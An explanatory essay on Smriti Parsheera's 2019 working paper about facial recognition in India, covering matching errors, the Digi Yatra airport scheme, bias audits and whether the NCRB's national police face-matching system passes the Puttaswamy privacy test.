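# Smriti Parsheera's 2019 Working Paper on Adopting and Regulating Facial Recognition in India

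## The paper, its author and the uses of facial recognition it describes

Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces to check or discover who a person is. In the late 2010s Indian ministries, police forces, schools and shops began to adopt it, for jobs as unlike one another as boarding aircraft, marking attendance and searching for suspects. Smriti Parsheera, a lawyer and policy researcher in New Delhi, published a working paper on this trend in December 2019, under the title *Adoption and Regulation of Facial Recognition Technologies in India: Why and Why Not?*

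When the paper came out, Parsheera was a fellow at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), a research institute in New Delhi, where she worked on technology policy. She is a lawyer by training. According to CyberBRICS's biographical page *Smriti Parsheera*, she studied at the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and the University of Pennsylvania, and held research posts at the Competition Commission of India and the United Nations Development Programme. An NIPFP recruitment notice, *Researchers in technology policy* (2020), lists her paper as Working Paper 05 of the Data Governance Network. Working Paper 04, published the same month by her NIPFP colleagues Rishab Bailey and Trishee Goyal, dealt with India's draft data protection law.

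The Data Governance Network was a collective of Indian research organisations. Its philanthropic funder, Omidyar Network India, writes in *Digital Society* that it paid the IDFC Institute, a think tank, to set the network up. Members wrote papers and discussed them at quarterly roundtables. They first met on 7 June 2019 at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, and the announcement, Internet Democracy Project's *Data Governance Network Kickoff Meeting* (2019), lists NIPFP among the four participating organisations. Members also collaborated with public bodies, including the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB), according to *The Data Governance Network* (2025), a retrospective by Artha Global, a policy organisation that counts the network among its projects.

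That bureau also prompted Parsheera's paper. On 28 June 2019, three weeks after the network's first meeting, the NCRB invited bids for a National Automated Facial Recognition System (NAFRS) for the police. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, gives the date in its Project Panoptic tracker entry, *NCRB's National Automated Facial Recognition System*. "It was a big trigger," Parsheera said later, in an interview for Scroll.in's *Facial recognition technology isn't wholly accurate at reading Indian faces, find researchers*. She thought the system could become the largest of its kind in the world. In 2017 the Supreme Court had ruled that privacy is a fundamental right (the Puttaswamy privacy judgment), and by the end of 2019 the government had introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in Parliament. Very little yet connected that constitutional standard or the unfinished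 statute to India's growing number of cameras.

This account of the paper relies on *Facial recognition technologies in India* (Parsheera, 2020), the author's own summary, dated 3 January 2020. Parsheera writes that most uses of the technology aim at convenience, efficiency, security or accountability. She grants that facial recognition might serve some of these aims, but says that those who adopt it often have no rigorous, open testing to show that it does, and that they fail to consider its harm to privacy and other liberties. She found no public consultation or systematic cost-benefit analysis for any of the uses she discusses. The data protection rules then in force applied to companies but not to most government agencies. Her central claim is that even a system that never made a mistake would need a legal justification, because someone would have to show that using it in a given setting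 was suitable and proportionate.

### How software matches a face

Facial recognition software works in stages because lighting, angle and expression change from one photograph to the next, making direct comparison of little use. India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, divides the process into face detection, feature extraction and recognition, according to Project Panoptic's *Brief explainer on Niti Aayog's discussion paper on facial recognition technology*. Detection finds the part of an image that contains a face. Extraction turns that face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template and journalists often call a faceprint. Scroll.in gives the distance between the eyes and the contours of the lips as examples of what the numbers record. In most current systems, a neural network learns from a large collection of photographs which numbers best separate one person from another,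 so nobody picks the features by hand.

To recognize a face, the software then computes a score for how similar two templates are and reports a match when the score passes a threshold the operator has set.

A system can use this comparison for verification, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be (one-to-one), or for identification, which checks whether a face matches anyone in a stored collection (one-to-many). Speakers at an Indian workshop, whose discussion appears in Carnegie Endowment's *Facial Recognition in India* (2020), gave unlocking a smartphone as the standard case of verification. They traced many of the privacy and rights concerns to identification, in which someone takes a person's picture and runs it against an often arbitrary database.

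Facial analysis is a different operation, although the same companies often sell it. The software estimates a trait such as gender or age from a face, without establishing whose face it is. Parsheera's summary treats analysis as one of the functions of facial recognition. *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya* (Jain and Parsheera, 2021), a later study she co-wrote, limits "facial recognition" to verification and identification and uses "facial processing" as the wider term that also includes detection and analysis. The stricter usage is better because a shop display that estimates a customer's age raises different legal questions from a police search to identify someone.

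Matching can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the system declares a match between two different people, and a false negative when it misses a match between two images of the same person. The threshold ties the two together. If an operator raises it, the system accepts fewer strangers and rejects more genuine users; if the operator lowers it, the reverse happens. Identification adds a difficulty of scale. Suppose that a comparison between two strangers yields a false positive with probability *f*, and that the collection holds *N* people. One search will then produce about *N* × *f* false positives. With an error rate of one in a million, a phone that compares its owner's face with a single stored template will almost never open for a passer-by. A search of ten million photographs at the same rate will turn up about ten wrong people. (These are round numbers for illustration,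 and real rates vary a great deal with the software and the pictures.)

### The four functions

Parsheera sorts the best-known uses into four groups according to what the system is for.

The first use is identity verification, and her main example is Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity scheme. Enrolment centres record a resident's fingerprints, irises, face and basic personal details, and the resident receives a permanent 12-digit number. The Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the scheme, had issued 1.3 billion numbers by March 2021, according to *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks of Various National Digial Identity* (2023). The records are stored in one central repository. To stop anyone from enrolling twice, the authority checks new biometrics against those already on file, using matching systems from three vendors. This check is a form of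 identification, although the everyday use of Aadhaar is verification. The same study cites the campaign group Privacy International, which objects that no one can do such checks efficiently across a population of about 1.4 billion.

The Aadhaar authority adopted face matching late, announcing in January 2018 that it would accept the face as one way for people to prove their identity. It then ordered telecom companies to start checking subscribers' faces. The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, which was separate from its 2017 privacy judgment, ended compulsory checks of this kind by private firms such as banks and telecom companies. Parsheera warned that the government could still use face matching to distribute welfare. In 2021 the government moved in that direction, announcing a pilot of facial recognition as one means of authentication at vaccination centres in the state of Jharkhand.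 It confirmed that the images would go to the Aadhaar authority, as Scroll.in reported. Private use also remains an issue. Thapliyal (2026), in *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*, reported on 30 November 2026 that the Delhi High Court had voiced serious concern about the growing use of AI and facial recognition to gather biometric data.

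The first group also includes attendance systems. The Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi had a home-grown system, Timble, that marked students present. Officials had proposed similar systems for pupils in Tamil Nadu's government schools and for all government teachers in Gujarat, where the aim was to catch absent teachers.

The second function is access control, in which the system verifies who someone is and then decides whether that person may enter a place or use a service. Examples include phones that unlock by face, cash machines that authorise withdrawals by face, and the airport scheme Digi Yatra.

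The third function, security and surveillance, worried Parsheera most. Her Indian examples are the proposed NAFRS and the systems that police in Delhi, Hyderabad and Punjab were already using. Her foreign examples are China's Skynet and Sharp Eyes projects and the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. Most of these depend on identification, and the person on camera has usually made no claim about who they are and may not know that the system is searching for a match.

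Her last group of uses is commercial. Facebook suggested names for the people in a photograph, chat apps laid filters over faces, and advertising screens estimated a viewer's age and gender to choose what to show. Chaayos, a chain of tea cafes, used facial recognition to take payments and record customers' reward points, and drew public criticism for it in 2019.

Parsheera groups uses by purpose, so the same technique can appear under several headings, and the commercial group includes uses with little in common technically, such as photo filters, which only need to detect a face, and photo tagging, which has to identify one. But grouping by purpose also makes new deployments easy to classify. *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (Sinha, 2024) describes five years of very rapid growth that had by then reached healthcare, a field absent from the examples in Parsheera's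 summary. The vaccination pilot still clearly fits under identity verification.

These groups of uses can overlap. A photograph that an official collects for verification can later be used for identification, since the template is the same in both cases. The NCRB's tender named the passport authorities as one possible source of images for the police, so a photograph submitted for a passport could end up in a database that officers search for suspects.

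The harm an error does, and who suffers it, also depends on what the system is used for. In a system like Aadhaar, Parsheera observes, a false negative means that the software fails to recognise a welfare recipient, who is then denied a benefit they are entitled to. In policing the graver error is the false positive, which can expose an innocent person to investigation, embarrassment and harassment. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. A strict threshold for declaring a match protects people from wrongful suspicion in a police search, but would turn away more rightful claimants at a ration shop. The stakes are usually lower at an airport gate, where a false negative delays a passenger by a few minutes if a staffed gate is open nearby.

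### Digi Yatra from trial to national scheme

India's Ministry of Civil Aviation launched Digi Yatra in 2018 to let domestic passengers pass through airports by showing their faces instead of papers. Passengers register with Aadhaar and scan a boarding pass, and cameras at the electronic gates confirm their identity. Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Delhi airports had been testing the project when Parsheera wrote her paper. She described it as "currently voluntary", and whether it was voluntary later became the centre of a dispute.

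The ministry issued a revised policy in 2021. The Digi Yatra Foundation, a joint venture, now runs the scheme. The state-owned Airports Authority of India holds 26% of the foundation and five large airports hold the other 74%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digi Yatra and the Defect in the Idea of Consent*. So the airports, which stand to gain from shorter queues and smaller staffs, own most of the organisation that signs passengers up.

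Complaints about this enrolment spread around the start of 2024, when the scheme covered about 13 airports. Biometric Update's *Air travellers allegedly having biometrics enrolled in Digi Yatra without consent* reports the account of Tavish Pattanayak, who was queuing at Delhi airport on Christmas Eve. He said security personnel checked the documents of people in the line and then asked them to look at a screen for a photograph. Only the small print on the screen explained what the photograph was for.

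A survey suggested that this was not an isolated case. LocalCircles, a platform that polls its own users, asked people who had flown from Delhi how they had come to join. Of 10,892 responses, 29% came from people who had signed up without knowing it and 15% from people who had found no regular queue, TravelBiz Monitor reported. The respondents were platform users who chose to answer, not a random sample of passengers, and those with a grievance may well have been keener to reply. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice was at Delhi, let alone nationally, but they make it hard to attribute the complaints to a few confused travellers.

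The government continued to say that DigiYatra was voluntary. In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, quoted in LocalCircles' *DigiYatra personal data survey*, the ministry said that the scheme was not mandatory and that manual gates remained available. It also told the fact-checking site BOOM, for *Voluntary or Mandatory DigiYatra Trend Puzzles Airport Passengers*, that registration at airport kiosks was "completely optional and voluntary". But according to The India Forum's essay *Digi Yatra*, the aviation minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, and the foundation's chief executive, Suresh Khadakbhavi, acknowledged that staff had enrolled people without consent, and both promised training. The essay found such assurances inadequate.

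On 18 July 2024 the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, wrote to the Ministry of Civil Aviation that passengers were still being forced to enrol in DigiYatra or enrolled without their knowledge, and that those who declined faced delays because airports kept too few other gates open. In its own account (SFLC.in, 2024), the group calls it illegal to tell passengers that the law requires them to register. Eleven days later, in answer to a question in Parliament, junior minister Murlidhar Mohol acknowledged media reports of use without explicit consent, repeated that the scheme was "purely voluntary", and pointed to publicity and to signs at airports (Ministry of Civil Aviation, *Enrollment of Passengers for DigiYatra*, 2024).

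The ministry and its critics can both be right, because the ministry described the rule and the critics described what happened at the gate. No one has produced a rule that obliges passengers to enrol, but a guard's instruction or a long manual queue can settle the matter before a passenger has thought about it. On the evidence, the critics have the stronger case about practice, at least for Delhi in 2024, since the officials in charge admitted the failures of consent. Training and signs would deal with enrolment without passengers' knowledge, but they wouldn't help a passenger who understands the choice and enrols because the other line is too slow.

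Digi Yatra has since grown far beyond its trials. By November 2026 it operated at 39 airports and had more than 26.5 million users, who had used it for over 110 million journeys, according to *Centre starts DigiYatra trial runs for international flyers in seven cities* (Lalitha, 2026). That average of about four journeys per user suggests that many people return to it willingly, although the total does not distinguish those who chose to enrol from those whom staff enrolled at the gate. The foundation plans to add 25 more airports in 2027.

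The ministry is also extending the scheme to international travel. In trials at seven airports during November and December 2026, Indian citizens with electronic passports can use it on selected Air India and IndiGo flights, and a wider rollout is planned for 2027. To enrol, a traveller must scan the passport with the Digi Yatra app, hold the phone against the passport's chip, take a selfie and confirm the details. A traveller would probably notice a guard doing all this, so unknowing enrolment should be rarer in these trials than it was at Delhi's domestic gates. Travellers who decline may still lose time if an airport keeps too few ordinary gates open.

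## Why accuracy is necessary but not sufficient

Much of the technical research on facial recognition aims to reduce its errors, and those who sell or adopt the technology often cite falling error rates as a reason to use it. Parsheera agrees that errors matter and expects technical progress to remove many of them. But she considers satisfactory performance "necessary, but not sufficient" for using a system. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

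1. A system's performance depends on where and how people use it, so a good result in one setting does not guarantee a good result in another.
2. Errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
3. Better data and software would reduce the errors, but would not remove the harms of surveillance that works as intended.
4. Good performance therefore cannot by itself justify using a system.

Researchers can test Parsheera's claims about settings and groups, which explain why accuracy is necessary. Her argument that accuracy is not sufficient rests on the harms surveillance causes even when it works. Better software could therefore weaken much of her evidence without undermining her conclusion.

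### From the laboratory to the street

The most favourable results that Parsheera cites come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests face-matching programs from developers around the world. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 127 programs, mainly on 26.6 million portrait photographs of 12.3 million people. With good photographs, the best programs could find a person among 12 million with an error rate below 0.2%. When NIST repeated a test from 2013, the best program of 2018 missed about a twentieth as many people as the best program of 2013. (Parsheera's summary dates the earlier results to 2015.) The researchers attributed the improvement to neural networks, which had replaced older methods.

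Parsheera quotes NIST's phrase "close to perfect recognition", along with its finding that some programs had error rates above 50%. The phrase applied only to comparisons between mugshots, the posed photographs that police take after an arrest, and to searches in which the software returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to examine. An investigator with a single photograph can review such a list, but an operator monitoring a crowd has to set a threshold and look only at the matches above it. In searches among 12 million people, Microsoft's program failed to put the right person at the top of the list 0.45% of the time. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the collection produced a false match, the same program missed the right person in 15.8% of searches for people who were in it.

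Ranked lists carry a separate risk because the software can rank someone first even when every match is low-confidence. In a Florida drug case that Parsheera describes, the defendant headed such a list with "one star of confidence". The court convicted the defendant, who had no access to details of the other candidates.

Some of Parsheera's examples concern conditions that tests of matching accuracy do not measure. A rural school that marks attendance by face needs electricity, a network connection and a working device. Researchers who tested 60 smartphones found that they could unlock 26 of them with a photograph of the owner. Parsheera feared that cheap phones would expose many Indian users to this trick.

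Facial recognition is harder with live cameras than with mugshots, and Parsheera uses London as her example. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray observed six police trials between June 2018 and February 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist of 306 to 2,401 people, depending on the day, and the system raised 46 alerts in all. Parsheera writes that 8 of the 46 were correct, a success rate of "about 19 percent", but 8 of 46 is 17%. The 19% comes from dividing by 42, because the researchers excluded three alerts that came before officers were in place on the street and one that repeated an earlier match of the same person.

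Officers in the control room rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible. Their colleagues lost four more people in the crowd and stopped the remaining 22. Identity checks showed that the system had matched 14 of these people incorrectly and eight correctly, so 36% of the completed stops were correct. Nobody checked the other 20 alerts, so there may have been more than eight correct matches, although officers had rejected most of the unchecked alerts.

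These numbers are small, and the police changed their cameras during the trials, so the results are a poor guide to the error rate of any current system. They are better evidence about human review, which police forces often offer as the safeguard against a false match. Specialist officers reviewed those 22 matches and judged them all credible, but nearly two-thirds were wrong.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how to count errors. Fussey and Murray mention a widely cited claim that 98% of British police matches were false. That figure is the number of false alerts divided by all alerts. Others divide the false alerts by all the faces the cameras scanned, which gives a far lower figure.

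Police and their critics can cite very different error rates for the same system and both be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist. The system recognises 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it raises about 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The police could report a false positive rate of one in 1,000, while critics could report that about 92% of the alerts were wrong.

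In general, if *P* people pass the cameras, *W* of them are on the list, *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are correct is

*hW* / (*hW* + *f*(*P* − *W*)).

When *W* is much smaller than *P*, even a small *f* produces more false alerts than true ones. A tenfold cut in *f* would still leave about 10 false alerts beside the 9 correct ones. At an airport gate, nearly everyone is who they claim to be, so nearly every match is correct, even though the same software's alerts can be mostly wrong in the street outside.

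### The two per cent figure from Delhi

The best-known Indian figure is much harder to interpret. In August 2018 the Delhi High Court, hearing a plea by the brother of a woman missing from an illegal placement agency, suggested that the police try facial recognition. Their counsel, Rahul Mehra, replied that the software was "not good" and that "there is only two per cent match", according to NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018). The headline presented the match figure as an accuracy rate, and Jain and Parsheera later cited it as one.

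Mehra seems instead to have meant the share of missing people for whom the software found a match. That share can be low because the software overlooked people or because their photographs were not in the collection. A year later the court asked why the system had matched fewer than 1% of missing children. According to Business Standard's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019), the central government blamed the software, a version so poor that it sometimes matched missing boys with girls. But the police told the court that very few states had uploaded data on missing children, and even a perfect program would do badly with so little data.

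So the 2% figure is evidence that the system was of little use for finding missing people, but it gives almost no indication of how many of its matches were false. In January 2019 the court called it "most unacceptable" that the software had not helped solve a single missing-child case, according to Business Standard's *Unacceptable that facial recognition software was not helpful in missing kids cases*. That is hard to reconcile with reports, which Parsheera repeats, that face matching under a 2018 court order had identified close to 3,000 missing children.

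A later figure from Delhi can be misread in a similar way. National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* reports, citing police records, that officers investigate matches above 80% before acting on them. Thresholds of this kind normally refer to a similarity score, although the article describes the figure as 80% accuracy. A score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many people the software searched through and how likely the suspect was to be among them.

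### Who bears the errors

Parsheera's claim about groups relied most on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately commercial tools from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified gender in 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Jain and Parsheera recount that the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Parsheera attributed the difference mainly to training data with too few darker-skinned women.

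The industry has objected that such results reveal little about recognition. The objection is valid but limited. A gender classifier sorts faces into two classes, while a matching program compares two templates, and a company can do one job badly and the other well. Parsheera's summary blurs this distinction by calling the products "facial recognition tools". On its own, *Gender Shades* shows that commercial facial analysis worked much worse for some people than for others, which makes it reasonable to suspect the same of recognition.

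Her other example did test recognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a database of arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Nearly 40% of those wrongly matched were people of colour, who made up only about 20% of Congress. If all members had been equally likely to be wrongly matched, about 6 of the 28 would have been people of colour, rather than about 11. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one test in 70. The difference in error rates was probably real, but 28 errors by one program at one threshold are too few to show its size, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer errors.

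NIST's 2018 report left out demographic differences, but the institute published a separate study of them in 2019. Jain and Parsheera cite it among several studies that found recognition accuracy itself varies between groups. This is better evidence because the objection about gender classification does not apply to it.

None of this research was about India. Parsheera thought it "easy to draw some parallels" with such a diverse country, which is plausible. But Indian society also discriminates by caste, religion, tribe and region, and an American test of skin colour cannot show whether errors vary by any of these.

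### The audit of Indian faces

In 2021 Parsheera and the economist Gaurav Jain published an audit that addressed part of this gap. They took photographs of candidates from the website where India's Election Commission publishes candidates' affidavits. They started with 49,346 entries for elections between May 2019 and November 2020, and removing duplicates and faulty records left 32,184 people from every state and union territory. The affidavits also gave each candidate's age and gender, which the researchers treated as the correct answers. They did not ask the candidates for consent, reasoning that these were public records of people who had chosen public life, and they kept the assembled photographs unpublished to prevent misuse.

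They tested four commercial tools: Microsoft Azure's Face, Amazon's Rekognition, Face++ and FaceX. They included FaceX because it is Indian and earlier research had suggested that software does better on faces from its home region.

The simplest task was to detect one face in each photograph. Amazon's tool failed in 0.05% of cases and Microsoft's in 3.17%, or slightly more than a thousand people. FaceX missed 865 people. Most of the pictures were front-facing portraits with even lighting and a plain background, so the tools would probably do worse on images from a street camera.

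All four tools misclassified the gender of women more often than that of men. Face++ was the worst, misclassifying 14.68% of women and almost no men. The gap between women's and men's error rates was 9.12 percentage points for FaceX and 2.14 for Amazon. The tools could only label a face male or female, so they were bound to be wrong about the 14 candidates registered as third gender.

An earlier study using the *Gender Shades* photographs had found that Face++ had an error rate of only 2.5% for women. Jain and Parsheera suggest that the company's training data contained few Indian faces. They also suspect that companies fix only the faults that researchers expose. Either could explain the gap, and so could other differences between the two sets of photographs. But the comparison shows that a good result on African and European faces did not guarantee a good result on Indian ones, which supports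 the claim that performance depends on context.

The tools did even worse at estimating age. When the researchers accepted any guess within two years of the true age, the tools failed in 71% to 84% of cases. With a ten-year margin, they still failed in 14.3% to 42.2%. They tended to guess too young, especially for older people. FaceX had the highest error rate, but it returns an age band from a fixed set, so the researchers had to use the band's midpoint, which may have inflated its errors.

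Jain and Parsheera state that their audit did not test recognition, and their 2023 account still lists it as future work. The Legal Quorum's *Facial Recognition and the Right to Privacy in India* cites the audit's gender and age errors and warns that "such error margins" could lead to wrongful tagging when police identify suspects. But getting a person's gender or age wrong is a different error from matching them to the wrong person.

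Some of the results still bear on recognition. Software cannot match a face it has failed to detect, which may spare a person from surveillance or keep someone from a welfare payment. Errors in classifying gender matter if the police use gender to narrow a search, because the filter could remove the person they want.

The audit also leaves out much of India's diversity. Only 11% of the candidates were women. The affidavits did not record caste or tribe, and the researchers refused to guess caste from surnames because one surname can belong to several castes. A newer collection, *IndicFairFace* (2026), balances Indian faces by region, but it is designed to audit vision-language models, which connect images with text, rather than to measure how well software matches faces.

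### Accuracy since 2019

Facial recognition has become much more accurate since Parsheera wrote. In NIST's 2018 test, with one false match allowed per 1,000 searches, the best program missed 10.7% of the people in a collection of 12 million and 1.6% in a collection of 1.6 million. By July 2024, a program from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% at the same false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The collections may differ in size, so the results are not exactly comparable, but the 2024 miss rate is about a tenth of even the lower 2018 rate.

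Progress has continued in 2026. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its program had come first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and had cut errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Singal reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) that other developers are close behind.

These gains change the watchlist illustration. An operator with better software can keep the old false positive rate and catch nearly all 10 wanted people, still with about 100 false alerts, or raise the threshold to reduce false alerts. If the false positive rate fell to one in 100,000 while the hit rate stayed at 90%, there would be 9 correct alerts and only one false one. So most alerts need not be wrong, and critics who rely on the earlier ratio of false to correct alerts should check it against current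 systems. But the result depends on the threshold, the cameras and the crowd, so a ranking based on mugshots doesn't establish how well a system would work on a particular street in Delhi.

Differences between groups have been harder to reduce. In September, Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that they remained in NIST's verification tests. IDEMIA says that it ranks in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Both statements can be true, because a program may have similar false positive rates across groups while its false negative rates differ. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer told that a system is fair should therefore ask which error rate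 the vendor compared, and between which groups.

Facial analysis also still depends heavily on context. NIST's rankings of age-estimation programs change with demographic group and image resolution, according to Singal's *NIST age estimation results* (2026).

Both of Parsheera's factual claims still hold, but less strongly than in 2019. Setting still affects performance, though good software now works in conditions where it would once have failed. Errors still fall unevenly across groups, but when there are very few errors overall, even a large relative difference may affect few people. The figures from *Gender Shades*, Congress and London are too old to cite as the error rates of current systems.

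### What an accurate system still does

If the software in the illustration never made a mistake, it would raise 10 alerts, all correct. It would still have scanned the faces of 99,990 people whom the police had no reason to look for.

Fussey and Murray report that Greater Manchester Police, in Britain, withdrew from a facial recognition scheme at a shopping centre after the scheme was judged disproportionate because of its effect on uninvolved shoppers. The surveillance camera regulator observed that the group the police hoped to find was minuscule compared with the number of people they scanned, and more accurate matching would not have changed that.

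The London trials also showed that accurate matching cannot make up for an outdated watchlist. Officers sometimes stopped people whom the software had correctly identified, but the courts had already dealt with the serious offences that put them on the list. Some of these people were still wanted for something minor, and the officers arrested them for that.

Parsheera's examples are mostly about power and anonymity. China's government has used facial recognition to profile and track Uighur Muslims, and protesters in Hong Kong covered their faces and tore down cameras. Researchers have shown that a face can link a person's dating profile to their other online accounts, so someone who uses their real name on one can no longer remain anonymous on another. Greater accuracy makes the harm worse in all these cases. Parsheera also draws on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that more representative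 data does little about injustice in the institutions that use it. A police force that singles out one community could do so more efficiently with software that recognised that community's members perfectly.

An advocate of the technology could rightly answer that greater accuracy reduces some harms and increases the benefits, since fewer innocent people are wrongly stopped and the police find more of the people they are looking for. Any judgment of whether a use is proportionate should therefore consider accuracy, and a system that was once too unreliable to justify might become acceptable as it improves. Parsheera's argument is consistent with this. It shows that users of facial recognition must justify more than the error rate, not that using facial recognition is always wrong.

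The main disagreement is over whether the scan itself does harm. In a survey of 1,092 Londoners that Fussey and Murray cite, 57% approved of police use of live facial recognition, although most of those under 40 did not. One could argue that a scan harms nobody if the police delete the data at once and look only for dangerous suspects, but no accuracy test can show what the police keep or whom they put on the watchlist.

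## Whether police use passes India's constitutional privacy test

Two Supreme Court rulings set out what a government in India must show to justify limiting someone's privacy. Both are named after K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge who challenged Aadhaar, and Parsheera calls both "Puttaswamy".

### The 2017 and 2018 rulings

In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The leading opinion set three conditions for any state interference: a law must authorise it, it must pursue a legitimate aim, and it must be proportionate to that aim. In a separate opinion, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added procedural safeguards against abuse. The court also recognised that the right extends to public spaces, according to Carnegie Endowment (2020).

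In September 2018 a bench of five judges applied this standard to Aadhaar, and the majority set out what proportionality requires. A measure must serve a legitimate aim and have a rational connection to it. No less intrusive alternative may work equally well, and the harm to the right must not outweigh the benefit. On this basis the majority upheld Aadhaar for welfare payments but struck down compulsory linking with bank accounts. It also quashed a government circular that made phone subscribers link their numbers to Aadhaar, because no law backed the circular. That holding matters for the police because it means an official instruction cannot replace a statute.

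In 2019 the Bombay High Court applied the privacy test and held that the state must show that its action is proportionate, and that invoking law and order or security is not enough. In principle, then, the police must justify a scan without the person scanned having to prove it was wrong.

### What the NCRB asked for in 2019

The tender document, NCRB's *Request For Proposal To procure National Automated Facial Recognition System (AFRS)*, describes a central web application that every police station in the country could search. Its stated purposes include identifying criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. The system would add new photographs from police records in all 36 states and union territories every 30 minutes. According to The Quint, it had to handle 15 million images and 2,500 simultaneous users. Project Panoptic puts the budget at 308 crore (3.08 billion) rupees, but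 in the tender that sum covers the whole second phase of the national police records network, which also includes mobile devices for police stations.

The NCRB wanted to match suspects against photographs from passport, prison and missing-children records, "or any other image database available with police/other entity". Parsheera thought this clause could link virtually every database in India to the system. Officers could also add pictures from newspapers, raids and members of the public to the criminal repository.

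The tender also covered live surveillance. The software had to capture faces from CCTV feeds, raise an alert when one matched a blacklist, and work with video from private organisations. So the NCRB was buying two quite different capabilities under one name. Officers could search a collection of photographs for someone they already suspected, and they could also check everyone who walked past a camera.

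### NAFRS under each part of the test

Parsheera concluded that sweeping police use of facial recognition would "fall foul" of the 2017 tests. Her summary gives this conclusion without working through the tests, but her objections mainly concern legality, rational connection and necessity.

The NCRB's case is weakest on legality. In 2019 the Internet Freedom Foundation sent the bureau a legal notice demanding that it withdraw the tender. The NCRB sent a detailed reply on 5 November, saying that NAFRS would run on the existing police records network, whose authority it traced to a 2009 Cabinet note. D'Cunha gives the foundation's account in *NCRB finally responds to legal notice on facial recognition*. A Cabinet note records a decision by ministers and is not a law passed by Parliament, so it can hardly authorise a national face database when a circular could not authorise the linking of phone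 numbers to Aadhaar.

The aims are legitimate, and Parsheera does not dispute them. The police can also show a rational connection more easily than she implies. A measure has to be capable of advancing its aim, and software that sometimes puts a wanted person on a list of candidates meets that standard. Her complaint that nobody had tested these systems openly has more force when a court weighs benefits against harms, because an agency that has not measured the benefit has little evidence of it. The foundation's argument that using the system on dead bodies was nearly pointless is unconvincing. It said that bodies begin to decompose within 24 hours, but an officer can take the photograph on the first day.

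Necessity is much harder to show. The NCRB could have built a narrower system that held only photographs of convicted and wanted people and let officers search for one suspect at a time after recording a reason. Before adding passport photographs and live video, it would need to explain why the narrower system was not enough. According to D'Cunha, the reply instead treated proportionality as unnecessary and cited device security and protection against unauthorised access. These measures protect the data from outsiders but do not limit how the police use it.

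The bureau promised that only the police would have access and that stations would follow a "well laid down standard operating procedure", according to The Wire's *Govt extends bidding deadline for facial recognition project a third time*. A good procedure would help, but the police could rewrite it whenever they liked, and citizens would have little means of enforcing it without a law behind it.

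The NCRB's best argument was that the system "only automates the existing police procedure" of comparing suspects' photographs with those in police databases, as quoted in The Next Web's *India is going ahead with its facial recognition program despite privacy concerns* (2019). This is a fair point about the first of the two capabilities, because detectives have always looked through albums of mugshots, and a computer that searches the same album faster intrudes only a little more. The argument fails for live video, because no police force ever had officers compare each passer-by with a national blacklist. It also fails for passport photographs, because the labour of searching them by hand used to protect people who had never been suspected of anything, and automation removes that protection.

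D'Cunha notes that much of the reply differed from the tender. NCRB officials also asked to recall the reply soon after sending it and did not say whether a final version would follow, so it is weak evidence of what the bureau intended. Parsheera accepted that the project might be slightly narrower than the tender suggested, but she expected its uses to widen once it existed.

On 22 June 2020 the NCRB cancelled the tender and issued a revised one, according to Internet Freedom Foundation's *IFF's Legal Notice to the NCRB on the Revised RFP*. Biometric Update's *India's new law enforcement face biometrics RFP* describes a request for a system that could store 10 million photographs and recognise people wearing masks. An undated NCRB page lists the facial recognition system among future plans. The status of NAFRS is unclear, and state and city forces have run the police deployments of 2026.

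### The gap in data protection law

The constitutional test was especially important in 2019 because Indian data protection law barely covered the police. Rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000 classed biometric data as sensitive, but they imposed duties only on "body corporates", which did not include the police.

The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 (the PDP Bill) would have closed part of this gap. It would have given government bodies the same general duties as companies, and required explicit consent for biometric data unless another ground applied, such as a law or a court order. Large-scale users of biometrics would have had to assess the risks first. The government could have banned some uses of biometric data, although Parsheera found no guidance on whom a ban could apply to or when.

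The bill then exempted most of what worried Parsheera, because its exemption covered any processing to prevent or investigate an offence or a "contravention of any law". An earlier draft, published in July 2018 by an expert committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, had required such processing to be necessary and proportionate. The government dropped that condition, along with the duty to process data fairly and reasonably and the committee's special protection for victims and witnesses. It also gave itself the power to exempt whole agencies on grounds such as public order.

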